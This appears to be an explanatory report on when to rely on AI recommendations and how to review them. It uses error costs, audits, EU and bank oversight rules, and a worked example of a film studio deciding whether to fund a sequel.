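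An imperfect reviewer can be worth using when one kind of mistake costs more than the other. If accepting a bad investment loses $20,000 and rejecting a good one loses $5,000, a reviewer who prevents four bad purchases but blocks four good ones saves $60,000, even though the number of wrong decisions stays the same.

The same calculation can help decide who should review the work. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI and check the result, or hand it over unchecked. The value of checking depends on the AI's error rate, the consequences of failure, and how good she is at finding and fixing errors. A worker who is poor at this may rationally skip the check, even though doing so harms her employer.

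In one of their examples, the worker is right 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 to her and 26 to her employer. Suppose doing the task herself takes 2 in effort, of which the employer bears 0.6. If she hands it to the AI unchecked, she loses 1.4 in expected results but saves 2 in effort, a net gain of 0.6. Her employer loses 2.6 and saves 0.6, a net loss of 2. A company in this position could assign the checking to someone better at it, or keep the task away from the AI.

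The reviewer's information advantage over the AI can also change during the decision. A producer who knows that the lead actor has fallen out with the director can tell the chatbot and ask again. She has more reason to rely on her own judgment when the information is confidential or hard to put into words, such as how the actor behaved at a reading.

| Situation | Sensible arrangement |
|---|---|
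| The AI has a good record on this kind of question and mistakes are cheap or reversible | Let it decide, then audit a random sample |
| A person knows something relevant | Give it to the AI if possible, and let the person decide where it still matters |
| Mistakes are costly, and someone can detect them | Check before acting |
| Mistakes are costly, and nobody can detect them | Commit less money, or commit it in stages |
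| The question is one of goals or taste | A person decides, using the AI for facts and forecasts |

Much of film-making falls in the fourth row. If nobody can tell whether a script will succeed, a second reader may add little. But the studio can limit its potential losses by paying for a rewrite and a test scene before committing the whole budget.

An audit checks the AI's decisions afterwards, so nobody has to override them when it makes them. If someone examines 60 randomly chosen decisions and finds no mistakes, the company can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 5 percent. That is enough for screening out weak applications, but perhaps not for approving payments. Audits work only when somebody can mark a decision as right or wrong, which is possible for invoices and budgets but not for choosing a script.

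### What supervisors and the law ask for

In 2011, US bank supervisors issued guidance asking banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who could identify a model's limitations and get changes made. This is closer to auditing an AI than to second-guessing each answer. A reviewer can follow every recommendation and still take part in effective challenge if she tests how the model performs and has the power to stop its use. The supervisors wrote the guidance for banks, so film studios and private investors have no duty to follow it.

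The European Union's AI Act comes closer to addressing over-reliance. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems and, as the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* points out, overseers are supposed to stay alert to automation bias. The rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, so a company that uses such a system should confirm which date now applies.

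Few of the decisions in this report fall under Article 14. The high-risk list includes hiring and judging whether a person is creditworthy, so it would cover software that did the job of Dell'Acqua's recruiters. It doesn't include choosing a script, dividing a marketing budget or picking shares for oneself.

The EU's data protection law separately limits decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect a person. A company can't avoid this limit by having someone approve the machine's answer without examining it. The reviewer needs the authority to overrule the decision and enough knowledge to weigh the evidence. Michael McDonald, whose name went on the cancelled humanities grants, would fall short of that standard because the DOGE employees overrode his objections.

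Even if these rules ensure that a competent person can intervene, her interventions may not improve anything. Her competence may also fade. According to the World Economic Forum article, people keep the skill to oversee a system by doing the work they have handed to it. The article recommends regular practice without the AI, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. This is an argument by analogy, and the article cites no experiment showing that such practice keeps reviewers of AI sharp. An employer could easily check by having reviewers decide a few cases alone each month and comparing their accuracy over time.

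### Whether to fund a sequel

A studio is deciding whether to make a sequel to a successful heist comedy. Its finance department expects a profit of $40 million if the film succeeds and a loss of $25 million if it fails. The decision meets every condition for review because it is expensive and hard to reverse, the staff know things about the cast that no chatbot does, and part of the question is what kind of films the studio wants to make. The figures and answers in this example are invented.

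**Write the criteria.** Before anyone asks an AI, the head of the studio writes down what would justify the film. It has to have a positive expected profit, and she has to believe that the story is worth telling apart from the first film's success. The first criterion gives her a threshold:

lowest acceptable chance of success = possible loss ÷ (possible loss + possible profit) = 25 ÷ 65 = 38%

A drop in the estimated chance from 65 to 50 percent would not change the financial answer, so the studio can focus on whatever might push the estimate below 38 percent.

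The heads of production, marketing and finance each write down the film's chance of success without seeing the others' figures. Their estimates of 60, 45 and 36 percent average 47 percent, which gives an expected profit of about $5.6 million. The head of the studio reads the script and writes that she would pass because it repeats the first film's plot.

Someone gives a chatbot the script, the budget and the first film's results, but withholds the estimates and opinions so that it is less likely to repeat them. The chatbot recommends funding the sequel and gives it a 65 percent chance of success.

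**Reversing the question.** In a new conversation, the same person says the studio is thinking of turning the sequel down, and asks whether that would be wise and how likely the film is to lose money. The chatbot agrees that turning it down is sensible and puts the chance of a loss at 50 percent. Because chatbots often give different answers to the same question, the studio repeats both versions several times and gets similar results. It disregards the recommendation, which depends on how the question is framed. The forecast also changes, from a 65 to a 50 percent chance of success, but both figures are above the threshold.

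**Sort the claims.** The chatbot's answers contain several kinds of statement, and each needs different treatment:

| Claim | Kind | What the studio does |
|---|---|---|
| The original star will return | Fact | Reads her contract |
| Sequels to comedies have usually earned most of what the first film did | Fact about other films | Looks up the figures, and asks which sequels they leave out |
| The film has a 65 percent chance of success | Forecast | Compares it with the staff's estimates and keeps it for scoring |
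| The thief's story feels unfinished | Taste | The studio head reads the script again |
| The studio should build a series it can return to | Goal | The studio head decides |

The second claim could mislead the studio even if the figures are right. Studios tend to make the sequels that look most promising, so the average for finished sequels is a poor guide to how a doubtful one would do if the studio made it.

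**Checking the facts** shows that the star's contract does not commit her to a second film. The staff estimate a 30 percent chance of success without her, which would mean an expected loss of $5.5 million. Reading the contract changed the financial case more than any argument over whether 47 or 65 percent was the better forecast.

**Reviewers should log any change from their first view.** On a second reading, the studio head decides that a new subplot about the thief's daughter gives the film a reason to exist. She now wants to fund the film if the star signs. She writes down that she changed her mind, that she reread the script because of the chatbot's remark about the unfinished story, and which scenes persuaded her. If she can't name any scenes, the remark alone may have persuaded her.

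**The record should name who decides.** This decision is hers and is recorded as hers, so she can't later attribute it to the chatbot or to the three department heads, whose estimates covered only the financial question.

**Scoring the forecasts.** If the star signs and the studio makes the film, the staff can score each estimate by squaring the difference between it and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. If the film succeeds, the chatbot's first forecast scores 0.12 and the staff's average scores 0.28. If it fails, they score 0.42 and 0.22.

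A studio can't tell from one film which forecaster is better. Even after 20 yes-or-no forecasts, there is about a one-in-five chance that an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time will have fewer correct answers than one who is right 60 percent of the time. A studio that makes two or three films a year should therefore also record forecasts that resolve sooner and more often, such as whether the shoot will finish on schedule. A good record on schedules would be a reason to trust the chatbot about schedules, but it wouldn't prove that the chatbot can predict ticket sales.

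### Which steps have evidence behind them

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Write the criteria | Reasoning only |
| Record independent estimates | Mixed: less deference in some experiments, but no clear gain in accuracy on faces or diagnoses |
| Consult the AI | Experiments: people with AI usually beat people without it, though few tests involve choosing films |
| Reverse the question | Reasoning, from evidence that wording and users' preferences change the answers |
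| Sort the claims | Reasoning, plus the association between dividing the work and better results |
| Check the facts | Experiments: clickable sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones |
| Log departures | Reasoning only |
| Name who decides | Reasoning, with some backing from the two court rulings |
| Score the forecast | Experiments on puzzles with immediate feedback and money, but not on results that take two years |

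The independent estimates may be worth recording even if they don't make this decision more accurate. Without them, the studio couldn't check later whether its staff improve on the chatbot's forecast or make it worse. The estimates take each department head a few minutes.

None of these experiments tested the steps together, and the routine could make the studio more confident without making it more accurate. It would also waste time on most decisions. Someone choosing between two posters for a weekend screening could ask the AI and use its answer, or show each poster to half the audience and compare ticket sales.
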